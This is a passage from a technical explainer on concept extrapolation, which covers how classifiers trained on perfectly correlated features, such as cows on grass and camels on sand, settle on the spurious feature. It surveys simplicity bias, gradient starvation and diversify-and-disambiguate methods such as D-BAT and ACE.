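# Concept extrapolation: learning a second feature that fits the same labels

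## Two features, one set of labels

Concept extrapolation is the attempt to get a machine-learning model to learn more than one feature that fits its training labels. It is needed when two properties always occur together in the training examples. A model can then match every label by relying on either property, and its training score doesn't show which one it uses. Methods for concept extrapolation help the model learn both properties by using additional, unlabelled examples in which one property sometimes appears without the other. The term comes from the mathematician Stuart Armstrong and Aligned AI, an Oxford company he co-founded. They also use it more broadly to mean extending any concept safely to situations that its makers did not foresee.

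*Diversify and Disambiguate* (Lee, Yao and Finn, 2022) illustrates the problem with photographs of cows on grass and camels on sand, which people have labelled "cow" or "camel". A classifier is a program that takes an input, here a photograph, and outputs one label from a fixed list. Training adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs match the labels people gave. A feature is any property of the input that the classifier could use to choose a label, and two stand out here, the animal and the ground. The people who labelled the photographs meant the animal, so it is the intended feature. The ground is a spurious feature because it matches every label even though nobody meant it. A classifier that checks only whether a photograph is mostly green or mostly yellow can still get a perfect score.

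Now suppose that 100 more photographs arrive without labels. Forty show a cow on grass and 40 show a camel on sand, as before, but 10 show a cow on sand and 10 show a camel on grass.

| Animal | Ground | In the labelled photographs? | Output of an animal classifier | Output of a ground classifier | Number among the 100 new photographs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cow | Grass | Yes | Cow | Cow | 40 |
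| Camel | Sand | Yes | Camel | Camel | 40 |
| Cow | Sand | No | Cow | Camel | 10 |
| Camel | Grass | No | Camel | Cow | 10 |

The original photographs and their labels form the labelled set, and the 100 new ones form the unlabelled set. Papers usually refer to the source and target distributions, which are the larger populations the two sets are drawn from. A conflict case is a photograph whose features point to different labels, such as a cow on sand. In *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) call the share of conflict cases in the unlabelled set the mix rate. Here 20 of the 100 photographs are conflict cases, 10 of each kind, so the mix rate is 20%.

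The correlation coefficient measures the same change on another scale. For two-valued features like these, it is 1 when they always go together and 0 when knowing one doesn't help predict the other. Animal and ground have a correlation of 1 in the labelled set and 0.6 in the unlabelled set. The ground therefore still predicts the animal fairly well, and the ground classifier gets 80 of the 100 new photographs right. Someone who looked only at that average might attribute the other 20 to ordinary classifier error.

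The two features are completely correlated in the labelled set when both match every label, so classifiers using either one are equally accurate there. The correlation would have been incomplete if a few of the labelled photographs had shown cows on sand, which the ground classifier would have mislabelled. Most existing research on spurious features, as Daniels and colleagues point out, deals with incomplete correlation. Its methods give the exceptions extra weight or repeat them during training.

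A medical example in Lee and colleagues seems to involve incomplete correlation. In one chest X-ray dataset, many images of patients with a pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) also show the thin drain that doctors insert to treat it. A standard classifier can learn to detect the drain, and it then does worse on untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. Since the drain appears in many of these images but not all, a hospital could in principle find labelled pneumothorax images without a drain and give them more weight in training. Under complete correlation, the data would contain no such images to reweight.

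### The formal problem

Daniels and colleagues state the task in terms of a human concept C, a rule that assigns the right label to every possible input. In the example, C maps each photograph to the animal in it. Let S be the distribution behind the labelled set and T the distribution behind the unlabelled set. On S the labels agree perfectly with C, and T carries no label information at all. Concept extrapolation is then the problem of producing a classifier f that reproduces C on T, using only labelled examples from S and unlabelled examples from T. The quantity to minimise is

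error(f) = probability that f(x) ≠ C(x), for an input x drawn from T.

In the 100-image example, this error is 0 for the animal classifier and 0.2 for the ground classifier, which misclassifies every conflict case. The people running the training cannot compute either number because T lacks the labels they would need. They can compute the error on S, which is 0 for both classifiers.

Under complete correlation, no method can reliably solve the problem as stated. Suppose two projects use the same photographs. A zoologist labels every cow 1 and every camel 0, while a land surveyor labels grass 1 and sand 0. A network receives its labels as numbers, so its training data are identical in both projects. But the right output for a cow on sand is 1 in the first project and 0 in the second. Any procedure that uses only the photographs and the numbers will treat the two projects alike, so it cannot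 be right in both. Researchers call such a problem underspecified because several answers fit the data equally well.

Lee and colleagues put the same point in terms of sets. For a small tolerance ε, they define the ε-optimal set as every function that the model could represent and whose average loss (the penalty for wrong outputs) on S is at most ε. Any two functions in this set give nearly identical outputs on examples from S, more or less by definition. Photographing another thousand cows on grass would therefore not help tell them apart, and neither would the usual test on labelled photographs held back from training.

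The ε-optimal set contains infinitely many functions, far too many to search. The unlabelled set reduces them to a finite number of cases, because two functions that give the same outputs on all the unlabelled inputs can count as one. In the example, suppose every candidate agrees on the 80 ordinary photographs, since those resemble the labelled ones. The candidates can still differ on the 20 conflict cases, which leaves 2²⁰ possible sets of outputs, or about a million. One belongs to the animal classifier and one to the ground classifier. Most of the others don't match any concept a person would recognise.

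Daniels and colleagues deal with this by assuming a short list of human concepts, C₁ to C_F, with the intended one first. Every pair on the list is perfectly correlated on S and less than perfectly correlated on T. They then replace the original goal with an intermediate one, which they call diverse generalization: train F classifiers, one for each concept on the list. Nobody knows beforehand which classifier will end up with which concept, so the definition includes an unknown matching, π, that pairs classifier i with concept π(i). The new quantity to minimise is a sum over the classifiers:

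total error = Σᵢ probability that fᵢ(x) ≠ C_π(i)(x), for x drawn from T.

With cows and camels, F is 2. One animal classifier and one ground classifier, in either order, give a total of 0. Two copies of the ground classifier score 0.2, because one of them has to be matched with the animal concept. A pair of hybrids does no better. If one classifier outputs "cow" when it detects a cow or grass, and the other only when it detects both, they disagree on all 20 conflict cases, but each is wrong on 10 of them whichever concept it is paired with.

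Setting F to 2 is itself a human judgement. In *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a 2022 podcast interview by Daniel Filan, Armstrong gave the example of pictures made from two handwritten digits, one above the other. Two zeros are labelled "zero" and two ones are labelled "one". People see two features, the top digit and the bottom digit, but each stroke would also do (the upper left curve of the top zero, for instance), so hundreds of features fit the labels. Which of them are worth separating depends on which ones disagree in the unlabelled pictures. The top and bottom digits are the useful features if many of those pictures show a zero above a one, but other features are useful if the pictures show digits whose left and right halves do not match. Similarly, nobody needs separate classifiers for a camel's humps and legs, because photographs rarely show one without the other.

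### Where the term comes from

Armstrong spent a decade at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre at Oxford University, working largely on the risks of AI. In 2020 he published a post on what he called model splintering, which happens when people state a goal in terms of certain concepts and those concepts then stop fitting the world. Concept extrapolation is the proposed remedy. *Concept Extrapolation*, the index page of his posts on the subject, defines it as the skill of taking a concept, a feature or a goal from a narrow training situation and extending it safely to a more general one. The general situation may be very remote, and the page's example is defining human beings in terms of quantum fields. In a post written with Rebecca Gorman, Armstrong separated ideas that the two had earlier grouped together, and defined value extrapolation as concept extrapolation applied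 to a value, a preference or a reward function.

Armstrong and Gorman founded Aligned AI in 2022, according to EnSpire Oxford's *Dr Stuart Armstrong, co-founder of Aligned AI*. It is a benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose. EA Forum's *Aligned AI* describes that purpose as reducing existential risk from AI through value extrapolation. Some readers of the founding announcement, *Why I'm co-founding Aligned AI*, were sceptical. One complained that Armstrong claimed to have a promising new line of attack without explaining what was new about it. Another asked how the idea differed from coherent extrapolated volition, an older proposal in which an AI works out what people would want if they knew more and had more self-control. Armstrong replied that the older proposal extrapolates a person, whereas his extrapolates features from one model of the world to another and can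 start without any knowledge of human psychology. This helps explain how a theory about human values could first be tested on pictures of digits.

*Concept Extrapolation*, a short primer by Franklin, Gorman and colleagues (2023), gives the clearest example of the broad sense. Before the twentieth century, death meant that the heart had stopped. The definition worked because a stopped heart went together with everything else that mattered, such as permanent unresponsiveness and the decay of the brain. Then surgeons learned to stop a heart and have the patient up and about the next day. A police AI with the old definition would arrest heart transplant surgeons. People changed the definition to brain death, and they may have to change it again if medicine learns to repair brains. Extrapolation in this sense means extending a concept to cases where the features that used to go together no longer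 do, while keeping as much of its meaning as possible.

The same primer also gives an example of the narrow sense, in which a classifier shown wolves on snow and foxes on grass may learn to tell white from green. Armstrong told Filan that he saw all such cases as lying on one continuum, from whether a car in a new colour is still a car to changes in what the world is understood to contain, as when relativity replaced Newtonian physics and the concept of energy had to be carried over. He said the work came to include image classification because the theory seemed far enough along to need practical experience, and he did not think images were especially relevant in themselves.

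Daniels and colleagues formalise the narrow sense, finding a second feature that fits the same labels, which omits much of the broad sense. The narrow sense assumes that the concept has a definite right answer on every new input, but many concepts don't. Armstrong's example is temperature, which can legitimately mean either the physicist's quantity or the sensation of feeling hot or cold. The narrow sense also needs an unlabelled set that already contains conflict cases, which may be impossible to collect. Nobody in 1850, for example, could have collected records of people who had recovered from a heart transplant. Success with cows and camels would therefore show that a method can separate features once examples of the separation exist, which is useful but far short of extending a concept to situations nobody has yet seen.

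Researchers reached the narrow problem from two directions. Lee, Yao and Finn, at Stanford University, reached it by studying why classifiers fail on new data, without needing a theory of splintering. Daniels and colleagues, including Armstrong and Gorman, combine the two lines of work. Aligned AI paid for part of their research, and their method, ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), has a patent pending. Armstrong still pursues the broad aim, now under the name "value generalisation". In *Value generalisation theory of change*, a post from August 2026, he argues that most ways AI alignment can fail are failures to generalise values, and he links this argument to model splintering.

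### Generating candidates and choosing among them

Work on the narrow problem has two stages, and Lee, Yao and Finn named their paper after them. The first, diversifying, trains several classifiers that all match the labelled set but give different outputs on the unlabelled set. The second, disambiguating, picks one of them. In the example, labelling one cow on sand is enough to choose between the animal classifier and the ground classifier.

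The first stage needs only the labelled and unlabelled sets, and it would give the zoologist and the surveyor the same pair of classifiers. The second stage needs something from outside the data to determine which classifier each of them should keep, such as a label for a conflict case or a person who inspects which part of the picture each classifier responds to. Daniels and colleagues also mention keeping all the candidates and using their disagreement to measure uncertainty, or combining them in case the intended concept is a function of several learned ones and matches none of them exactly.

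Choosing between two good candidates may take as little as one label, so most of the technical effort goes into producing them. Simply training two networks separately usually yields two ground classifiers instead of one of each kind, because trained networks tend to rely on whichever feature is easiest to learn, a tendency known as simplicity bias.

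## Why training settles on one feature

When the labels fit the animal and the ground equally well, they can't determine which one the model learns, so the preference must come from the training procedure. Most networks learn by gradient descent, which starts with arbitrary values for the model's internal numbers, called weights, and changes them in many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. A model with two weights is enough to show how these steps favour one feature.

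### A model with two weights

Suppose two numbers describe each photograph. The ground is +3 for grass and −3 for sand, and the animal is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The ground gets the larger numbers because it is the stronger feature: it fills more of the picture and changes more pixels. The label is +1 for "cow" and −1 for "camel". The model computes

output = w₁ × ground + w₂ × animal

and answers "cow" if the output is positive. Its margin m on a labelled photograph is the output times the label, so m is positive for a right answer and grows as the output moves further from zero. The usual loss for such a model is the logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−m)), which keeps falling as the margin grows but never reaches zero.

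For a cow on grass, one step of gradient descent adds 3ηp to w₁ and ηp to w₂. Here η is the step size, and p = 1/(1 + e^m) is how steeply the loss still falls as the margin grows. A camel on sand produces the same changes, because its features and its label all switch sign. The first weight therefore always moves three times as far as the second, and if both start at zero they stay at 3 to 1. Each weight then multiplies its own feature, which is again three times as large for the ground, so the contributions to the output stand at 9 to 1. With η = 1, training goes like this:

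| Steps | w₁ | w₂ | Ground's contribution (cow on grass) | Animal's contribution (cow on grass) | Output for cow on grass | Output for cow on sand |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.50 | 5.00 | −4.00 |
| 2 | 1.52 | 0.51 | 4.56 | 0.51 | 5.07 | −4.05 |
| 100 | 2.1 | 0.7 | 6.3 | 0.7 | 7.0 | −5.6 |

From the first step on, the model labels every cow on sand "camel", and more training only makes it more confident.

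The table also shows that learning almost stops after one step. The ground has already pushed the margin to 5, so p, which scales the updates to both weights, has dropped from 0.5 to 0.007. After 100 steps, the animal's contribution reaches only 0.7, whereas it would have reached about 4.6 if the photographs had shown only the animals. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term "gradient starvation" for this effect, in which a quickly learned feature uses up the training signal that a slower one needs.

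The same ratio comes out of a well-known theorem. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that when a linear model can classify the training data perfectly, gradient descent on the logistic loss converges to the direction of the largest-margin solution, meaning the smallest weights that give every training example a margin of at least 1. In the example, this means minimising w₁² + w₂² subject to 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 1. Using the animal alone would take w₂ = 1, which gives a sum of squares of 1, while using the ground alone would take w₁ = 1/3, which gives 0.11. The minimum is 0.10, at w₁ = 0.3 and w₂ = 0.1, where the ground contributes 0.9 to the margin and the animal contributes 0.1. The animal therefore has some influence, but never enough to decide a case where the two features conflict.

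### Why a new random start rarely helps

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) treats underspecification as a problem of trust, because models with equally good test scores can behave very differently once people use them. Training may not pick evenly among the many solutions, so repeatedly retraining from different random weights might not produce the animal classifier.

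The luckiest possible start in the example is w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, where the model uses only the animal and gets every conflict case right. One step later the weights are about 0.81 and 1.27, so the ground contributes 2.4 and the animal 1.3, and the model now classifies a cow on sand as a camel. Soudry and colleagues' theorem holds for any starting point. The largest-margin part of the weights keeps growing, though only with the logarithm of the number of steps, while what remains of the starting weights stays small by comparison.

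This depends on the loss. *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) contrasts the logistic loss with losses that are minimised at a finite output, where the end point depends on the start. One of these is squared error, which penalises the distance between output and label. The lucky start already outputs exactly +1 for cows and −1 for camels, so training with squared error would not move it. Soudry and colleagues also note that other optimisers, such as Adam, change the bias.

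No such simple theorem covers every network with many layers, but repeated training runs give similar results. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, trained networks independently on data with one simple and several complex features, and found that ensembles of these networks still relied on the simplest feature alone. On natural images, restarts can add some variety, although each run still has the same bias towards what is easy. Yunis (2026), in *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks*, compared ten small image networks, trained separately, with one network four times as wide. A simple classifier built on the ten networks' internal features reached 29.8% accuracy on a different task, against 25.1% for the wide network.

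### What deep networks add

The two-weight model is given measurements of the animal and the ground. A deep network starts from pixels and has to learn to compute both features, so which one training settles on depends on how hard each is to learn as well as how large it is.

Shah and colleagues defined the simplicity of a feature as the number of straight pieces needed in the boundary between the classes, with fewer pieces meaning a simpler feature. One cut is enough if all positive examples lie to the right of zero and all negative ones to the left. If the classes alternate in five bands along a line, the boundary needs four cuts. The researchers built 50-dimensional datasets with one simple coordinate and 49 banded ones, where any single coordinate was enough to determine the label. To find out which coordinates a trained network used, they shuffled the values of one kind across the examples,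 which broke their link to the labels. The network did no better than guessing when the simple coordinate was shuffled, but shuffling all the banded ones did not affect its performance, even in a test with 249 banded coordinates and one simple one.

Their image dataset, MNIST-CIFAR, became a standard test. Each picture has a handwritten digit on top and a small colour photograph below. Zeros always come with cars and ones always come with trucks. Shah and colleagues trained four common image networks on 50,000 such pictures, and all four reached 100% accuracy using only the digit. The vehicles were learnable too, since one of the networks, GoogLeNet, told cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when the pictures had no digits.

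The bias can lower accuracy even on ordinary test data. In another of their datasets, the simple coordinate could give at most 95% accuracy, while each of the banded ones could give 100%. The networks again used only the simple coordinate and scored about 95%. Training may therefore settle on an easy feature even when a harder one would give higher accuracy.

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguished two things that a feature's "strength" can mean. Its predictivity is how often it indicates the right label, and its availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input. They generated data from two hidden features and made one more available by multiplying it, or the other less available by passing it through layers of a random network. In one setting, the less available feature indicated the label 90% of the time, while the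 more available one did so 85% of the time but was 64 times as large. Networks relied on the more available feature more than the best possible classifier would, and this excess reliance was greater in deeper networks.

The same happened with images. A network relied more on a large coloured circle than on a small coloured square, even when the square predicted the label better. On Waterbirds, a dataset of land and water birds pasted onto land and water backgrounds, networks relied on the background more than was justified by how well it predicted the label. Shrinking the background or removing its colour made them better at recognising the bird. This is probably the most direct evidence that networks rely on the grass instead of the cow partly because the grass fills so much of the image.

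Their linear models showed almost no bias towards the more available feature, which seems to contradict the two-weight example. The difference is probably in the data. Their classes overlap, so the loss has a finite best solution, and a linear model can reach it by giving the larger feature a smaller weight. In the cow example the classes don't overlap and the loss can always fall further, so the preference for small weights determines which feature the model relies on. They also proved, for an approximation of wide networks with one hidden layer, that the bias is absent if the layer is linear and present if it uses the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero.

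### Starvation in deeper models

Pezeshki and Lajoie (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, extended the starvation argument to deep networks, using an approximation that treats the output as linear in the weights. They say that feature 1 starves feature 2 if strengthening feature 1 lowers the trained network's response to feature 2. They proved that this happens whenever training couples two features of unequal strength. In a small experiment, they trained a network on two interlocking crescents of points, and it learned a curved boundary that used both directions of the plane. When they moved the crescents slightly, until a straight line could just separate them, the network learned nearly that line and ignored the second direction.

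Their remedy, spectral decoupling, penalises large outputs so that no single feature can push the margin up and end the learning. They tested it on coloured digits whose colour matched the label 80 to 90% of the time in training and 10% in the test. Standard training scored 23.7%, spectral decoupling 68.4%, and a network trained on grey digits 73.0%. They tuned all the methods with access to the test data, so the 68.4% is better read as what the penalty can achieve than as what a user would get. The labelled set also contained many conflict cases. This matters because, in the two-weight model, a penalty on outputs changes the size of each step, but every labelled photograph still moves the weights in the ratio 3 to 1.

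Pezeshki and Lajoie describe a network trained on a chess book in which a red arrow marks the best move on every board. The network can learn to play chess or to follow the arrows. They think learning to follow the arrows is harmless in itself, but training then no longer pushes the network to learn chess. Concept extrapolation is based on much the same view, since it keeps the ground classifier and tries to learn the animal classifier too.

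### Newer work on the bias

Research from 2026 mostly confirms this account when the two features are completely correlated, but complicates it in other cases. Yunis retrained a plain four-layer network on MNIST-CIFAR. Swapping the digits in the test pictures reversed nearly all its answers, while swapping the vehicles had almost no effect.

*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) gives the strongest theoretical result. The inputs are long lists of +1s and −1s. The label depends on whether the first two entries are equal, which no linear model can compute, and the third entry is a spurious feature that matches the label in all but a fraction λ of examples. At first the network's sensitivity to each feature grows by about the same factor at each step, but the spurious feature has a large head start. It soon makes the margins large,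 which exponentially suppresses the growth of the intended feature. If λ shrinks quickly enough as the lists get longer, accuracy on the examples where the third entry misleads tends to zero, even with enough data to learn the intended rule on its own.

When λ stayed well above zero in their simulations, the spurious feature instead stopped growing and shrank, and some of the network's units picked up the intended one. *When Data Imbalance Helps* (2026) proposes a similar mechanism. Once the model has fully learned the shortcut, examples that agree with it produce little training signal, so most of the remaining signal comes from the few that conflict with it. Starvation therefore partly corrects itself if the labelled set has exceptions. Under complete correlation there are no conflict cases, and the signal fades.

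Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, reach a compatible result by starting from the idea that learning is compression. They add the length of the model's description to the length of the description needed for the labels it fails to predict. More data moves a network from a simple feature to a complex one only if better predictions shorten the second description by more than the complex model lengthens the first. When cows are always on grass, the animal predicts no label that the ground misses, so no amount of such data would justify the switch. Predictivity and availability may also not be fully independent, since *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut becomes more available as it matches the labels more closely.

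It is less clear how much of the bias is due to the optimiser. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) compared ordinary gradient descent in small random batches (SGD) with Muon, a newer optimiser that makes updates equally large in all directions of a weight matrix. Each training picture of a digit had one bright pixel added, whose position indicated the digit. When the pixel was later moved to the wrong position, the SGD network followed the digit more often and the Muon network followed the pixel. SGD learns features one at a time, starting with the strongest, which here was the digit. With a brighter pixel, Muon did better. So the bias sometimes favours the intended feature, but predicting whether it will requires knowing which feature is stronger. On MNIST-CIFAR, Yunis found that networks trained with Muon also ignored the vehicles.

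In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026), Li, Gai and Zhang present a theory in which full-dataset gradient descent favours the shortcut, while SGD, which uses random batches, favours the intended feature. The theory assumes that the network already contains a separate part for each feature. Shah and colleagues used random batches and still got the shortcut, as did LaBonte and Muthukumar, so this can hardly be a general rule. Gradients may not be the whole explanation. *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) cites evidence that methods without gradients also favour simple solutions, perhaps because far more weight settings produce them.

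### Is the other feature missing or unused?

A network that ignores the animal may never have learned to detect it, or may detect it but give it too little weight. The second problem would be much easier to repair. The earlier layers of a network turn a picture into a list of numbers, and the last layer is a linear model on that list, like the two-weight model but with more inputs. If the list encodes the animal, changing the last layer is enough.

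Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, found that a network that relies on a spurious feature has often learned the intended one too. They trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which bird type and background were perfectly correlated. Its worst-group accuracy, meaning its accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst, was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network scored 94%, close to the 95.5% of a network trained only on grey backgrounds. The network could evidently recognise the birds, but the background had more influence on its predictions when the two conflicted.

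This network had already been trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, so it may have learned to recognise birds there. A second experiment used networks without this earlier training. Each picture again had a zero or a one on top, with another digit (seven or nine), a piece of clothing (coat or dress) or a vehicle (car or truck) below. After training with complete correlation between the two halves, all the networks scored 0% on conflict cases. Kirichenko and colleagues then fitted a new last layer to the networks' internal features, using labelled examples in which the halves were no longer correlated. The new layer identified the lower digit or the garment with high accuracy, but not the vehicle, where the gap in difficulty between the halves was greatest.

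Yunis's newer test supports this. A classifier using the middle layers of five networks distinguished cars from trucks with about 65% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The networks came from the early rounds of a procedure that retrains while blocking previously learned features. Yunis thinks the 65% figure is probably too high because the classifier was large enough to do some of the learning itself.

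The information may also get lost in later layers. *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations* (Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky, 2024) found that networks sometimes discard important attributes towards the last layer, and that a classifier using features from all layers had better worst-group accuracy on several benchmarks. *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks* (Konstantinov, 2025) traced the shortcut to layers throughout the network, with early layers mostly encoding the spurious feature and deep layers mostly forgetting the intended one. Last-layer retraining assumes that networks learn both features, but LaBonte and Muthukumar write that this assumption still lacks a theoretical justification. In their proof for near-complete correlation, the intended feature hardly develops. I would therefore read "often there" narrowly.

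The intended feature is likely to be present in the network if the network has had relevant earlier training or if the two features are similarly hard to learn, but largely missing if the other is much easier.

Even when the feature is present, last-layer retraining needs labels that concept extrapolation doesn't. Suppose the internal features are exactly the ground at strength 3 and the animal at strength 1. As in the two-weight example, refitting the last layer on the original photographs makes the ground contribute nine times as much to the decision as the animal. If we add one labelled cow on sand, its margin, −3w₁ + w₂, must also be at least 1. The smallest weights that satisfy both conditions are then w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 1, so the ground no longer affects the decision. Real networks have many more internal features and need more examples. *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for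 Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* (2023) lists a small set balanced across the groups as a requirement of the method.

### Why reweighting has nothing to work on

Even if the labelled set already contains a few conflict cases, standard training may make poor use of them. *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) analyses the same kind of two-feature model. The spurious feature dominates when its strength times (2α − 1) exceeds the strength of the intended feature, where α is the share of labels the spurious feature matches. If the ground has strength 3 and the intended feature has strength 1, the ground dominates when it matches more than two thirds of the labels.

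*Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy* (Puli, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a linear model trained on 1,000 examples. Each example had one feature that always matched the label, a shortcut feature ten times as large that matched it 90% of the time, and 298 numbers of random noise. After training, the model classified all 1,000 correctly, including the hundred or so in which the shortcut was wrong. On new data in which the shortcut was usually wrong, it scored below 40%. It had used the shortcut for most training examples and memorised the exceptions by their noise, which took smaller weights than relying on the feature that always matched the label.

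Reweighting methods give such exceptions more weight in training. Group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation) sorts the labelled examples into groups, such as cows on grass and cows on sand, and concentrates training on the group with the highest loss. Group DRO needs to know each example's group, but Just Train Twice (JTT) doesn't. JTT trains one model, then trains a second with extra copies of the training examples the first got wrong, assuming that these are mostly conflict cases.

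These methods can work well even when exceptions make up a very small share of the training data. In a dataset of celebrity faces that Pezeshki and Lajoie used, the task is to tell blond from dark hair, and only 0.85% of the training pictures show blond men. Standard training had a worst-group accuracy of 40%, and Group DRO reached 88%. However, the training set has about 162,000 pictures, so it still includes 1,387 pictures of blond men.

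Under complete correlation, the labelled set contains no photographs on which the two features disagree. Group DRO can reweight only cows on grass and camels on sand, and the ground classifier gets both right. JTT's first model makes no mistakes, so JTT has no examples to duplicate. If the first model stops training early enough to make some, they will be on unusual pictures of the ordinary kind, perhaps a blurred cow on grass, where both features still agree. In the two-weight model, every labelled photograph moves the weights in the ratio 3 to 1, so any positive importance weights give the same ratio. A cow on sand, with its features at −3 and +1, could move them in another direction, but under complete correlation such inputs exist only in the unlabelled set.

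## What unlabelled data can and cannot reveal

The animal classifier and the ground classifier give different answers on an unlabelled photograph of a cow on sand, but the photograph doesn't show whether the right answer is "cow" or "camel".

Lee and colleagues compare the functions in their ε-optimal set by their outputs on the unlabelled inputs, because all of these functions fit the labels. At a mix rate of zero, the animal classifier and the ground classifier would give the same output on every unlabelled input, so this comparison could not distinguish them.

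Since the labels give no reason to prefer one member of the ε-optimal set, Lee and colleagues argue that a learner should cover as much of the set as possible. They tested this on points in a plane, where the labelled points filled two opposite quarters and the unlabelled points filled all four. The labelled classes can be separated by a vertical line, a horizontal line, or any line through the centre that tilts between them. They trained 20 linear classifiers to fit the labels and disagree on the unlabelled points, and the resulting lines covered the whole range, including the diagonal. However, only the vertical and horizontal lines correspond to a single feature.

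### Counting the candidates

Lines in a plane are a small family of classifiers, whereas a large neural network can fit almost any labels on a finite set of inputs. In *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification*, Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) count qⁿ ways to label n unlabelled inputs with q classes, all consistent with the labelled set. Of the million or so ways to label the 20 conflict cases, only 211 agree with the animal classifier on at least 18, so a labelling picked at random would do that well about once in 5,000 tries. If the network can also assign any labels to the 80 ordinary photographs, there are 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, ways to label all 100 inputs.

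Training several classifiers that disagree with one another does not guarantee that any of them is accurate. Benoit and colleagues prove that for n unlabelled inputs there can be 2n − 1 classifiers, any two of which agree on at most half the inputs, while none is right on more than half. With four conflict cases, for example, one classifier can be the ground classifier, which gets all four wrong, and six others can each get a different pair right. Any two of these seven agree on two cases or on none, yet none of them is more accurate than guessing at the animal. With 20 conflict cases there can be 39 such classifiers.

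In practice two classifiers are often enough. Benoit and colleagues attribute this to biases from the network's architecture and earlier training, which steer it towards sensible classifiers. One of the methods they tested was D-BAT, which Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Agree to Disagree*. It first trains an ordinary classifier, then a second one that fits the same labels but disagrees with the first on the unlabelled set. Extra classifiers didn't make up for a poor choice of network. On completely correlated Waterbirds, with the second-best network for the method, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy was 57.1% with either two or five classifiers.

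Disagreement therefore has to be combined with a preference for natural features. Pagliardini and colleagues want classifiers that are "diverse yet simple", drawn from the few simplest that fit the labels. The simplicity bias that causes the original problem also helps solve it, because once disagreement rules out the ground, the next simplest feature is more likely to be the animal than an arbitrary pattern.

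Daniels and colleagues prefer boundaries that run through regions with little data. Few photographs show anything halfway between a cow and a camel, so a boundary through that gap is more likely to match a human concept. They cite the natural abstractions hypothesis as support. This is the conjecture that different learners tend to arrive at similar concepts because of how the world is structured. The preference for such boundaries is still an assumption about which features people care about, and the unlabelled data can't confirm it.

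### Disagreement without a second feature

A disagreement loss is a training penalty that pushes two classifiers to give different answers on unlabelled inputs. If the preference for natural features is too weak, training can reduce this penalty without teaching the second classifier anything about animals. Lee and colleagues describe an extreme case in which the second classifier copies the first and reverses its answer on every unlabelled input. In the cow example, the two classifiers would disagree on all 100 photographs although both use only the ground. The second classifier would label a cow on grass "camel" and identify the animal correctly only in the 20 conflict cases.

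With two classes, reversing the ground classifier only on the conflict cases gives exactly the animal classifier's answers, so reversal isn't always wrong. The harm comes from reversing it on the 80 ordinary photographs. The labels offer some protection against this, because those photographs look like labelled ones. Benoit and colleagues analyse a two-dimensional example in which half the unlabelled points are conflict cases, and conclude that D-BAT's best second classifier is the spurious one reversed. But that classifier also gets every labelled point wrong, because a linear classifier in their example can't reverse its answers on the unlabelled points alone. It can therefore be the best only if the disagreement loss outweighs the loss on the labelled points.

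A deep network may be able to fit every label and still disagree with the first classifier on all 100 new photographs if something in each picture shows which set it came from. Suppose only the new photographs have the date printed in the corner by the camera. The second classifier can then use the ground, as the first does, when there is no date, and reverse its answer when there is one.

Pagliardini and colleagues warn that their method fails to produce diverse features when telling the labelled and unlabelled sets apart is easier than learning another feature, so a badly chosen unlabelled set can introduce a new shortcut. Larger networks learn such shortcuts more easily. The researchers give this as one reason why the weight they used for the disagreement loss ranged from 1 down to one millionth across their experiments.

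Daniels and colleagues suggest penalising differences between the network's internal features on the two sets. This would discourage the network from using the date but not from using the ground, because grass and sand are equally common in both sets. Pagliardini and colleagues make the same point about coloured digits, where a classifier that uses only colour already treats both sets alike.

The second classifier can also go wrong when the two sets look much the same overall. Suppose that 20 of the new photographs happen to show a fence, that none of the labelled ones do, and that fences are as common in conflict cases as in ordinary photographs. A classifier that reverses its answer whenever there is a fence also fits every label:

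| Second classifier | Disagreements with the ground classifier, out of 100 | Animals identified correctly, out of 100 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses the animal | 20 | 100 |
| Uses the ground, reversed if there is a date | 100 | 20 |
| Uses the ground, reversed if there is a fence | 20 | 68 |

The fence classifier disagrees exactly as often as the animal classifier, so checking the rate of disagreement would not tell them apart. About 5 × 10²⁰ different sets of 20 photographs can be chosen from 100, and only one consists of the conflict cases. According to Daniels and colleagues, one fundamental limitation of ACE is that its classifiers may learn to disagree based on unrelated features while still fitting the labels.

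They also require, at minimum, that no other classifiers score better than the true concepts on any loss used for this problem. They call such a loss proper, and stress that being proper is not enough. The standard training loss is proper, since an animal classifier and a ground classifier together reach its minimum, but two ground classifiers reach it too.

### A proof for two features

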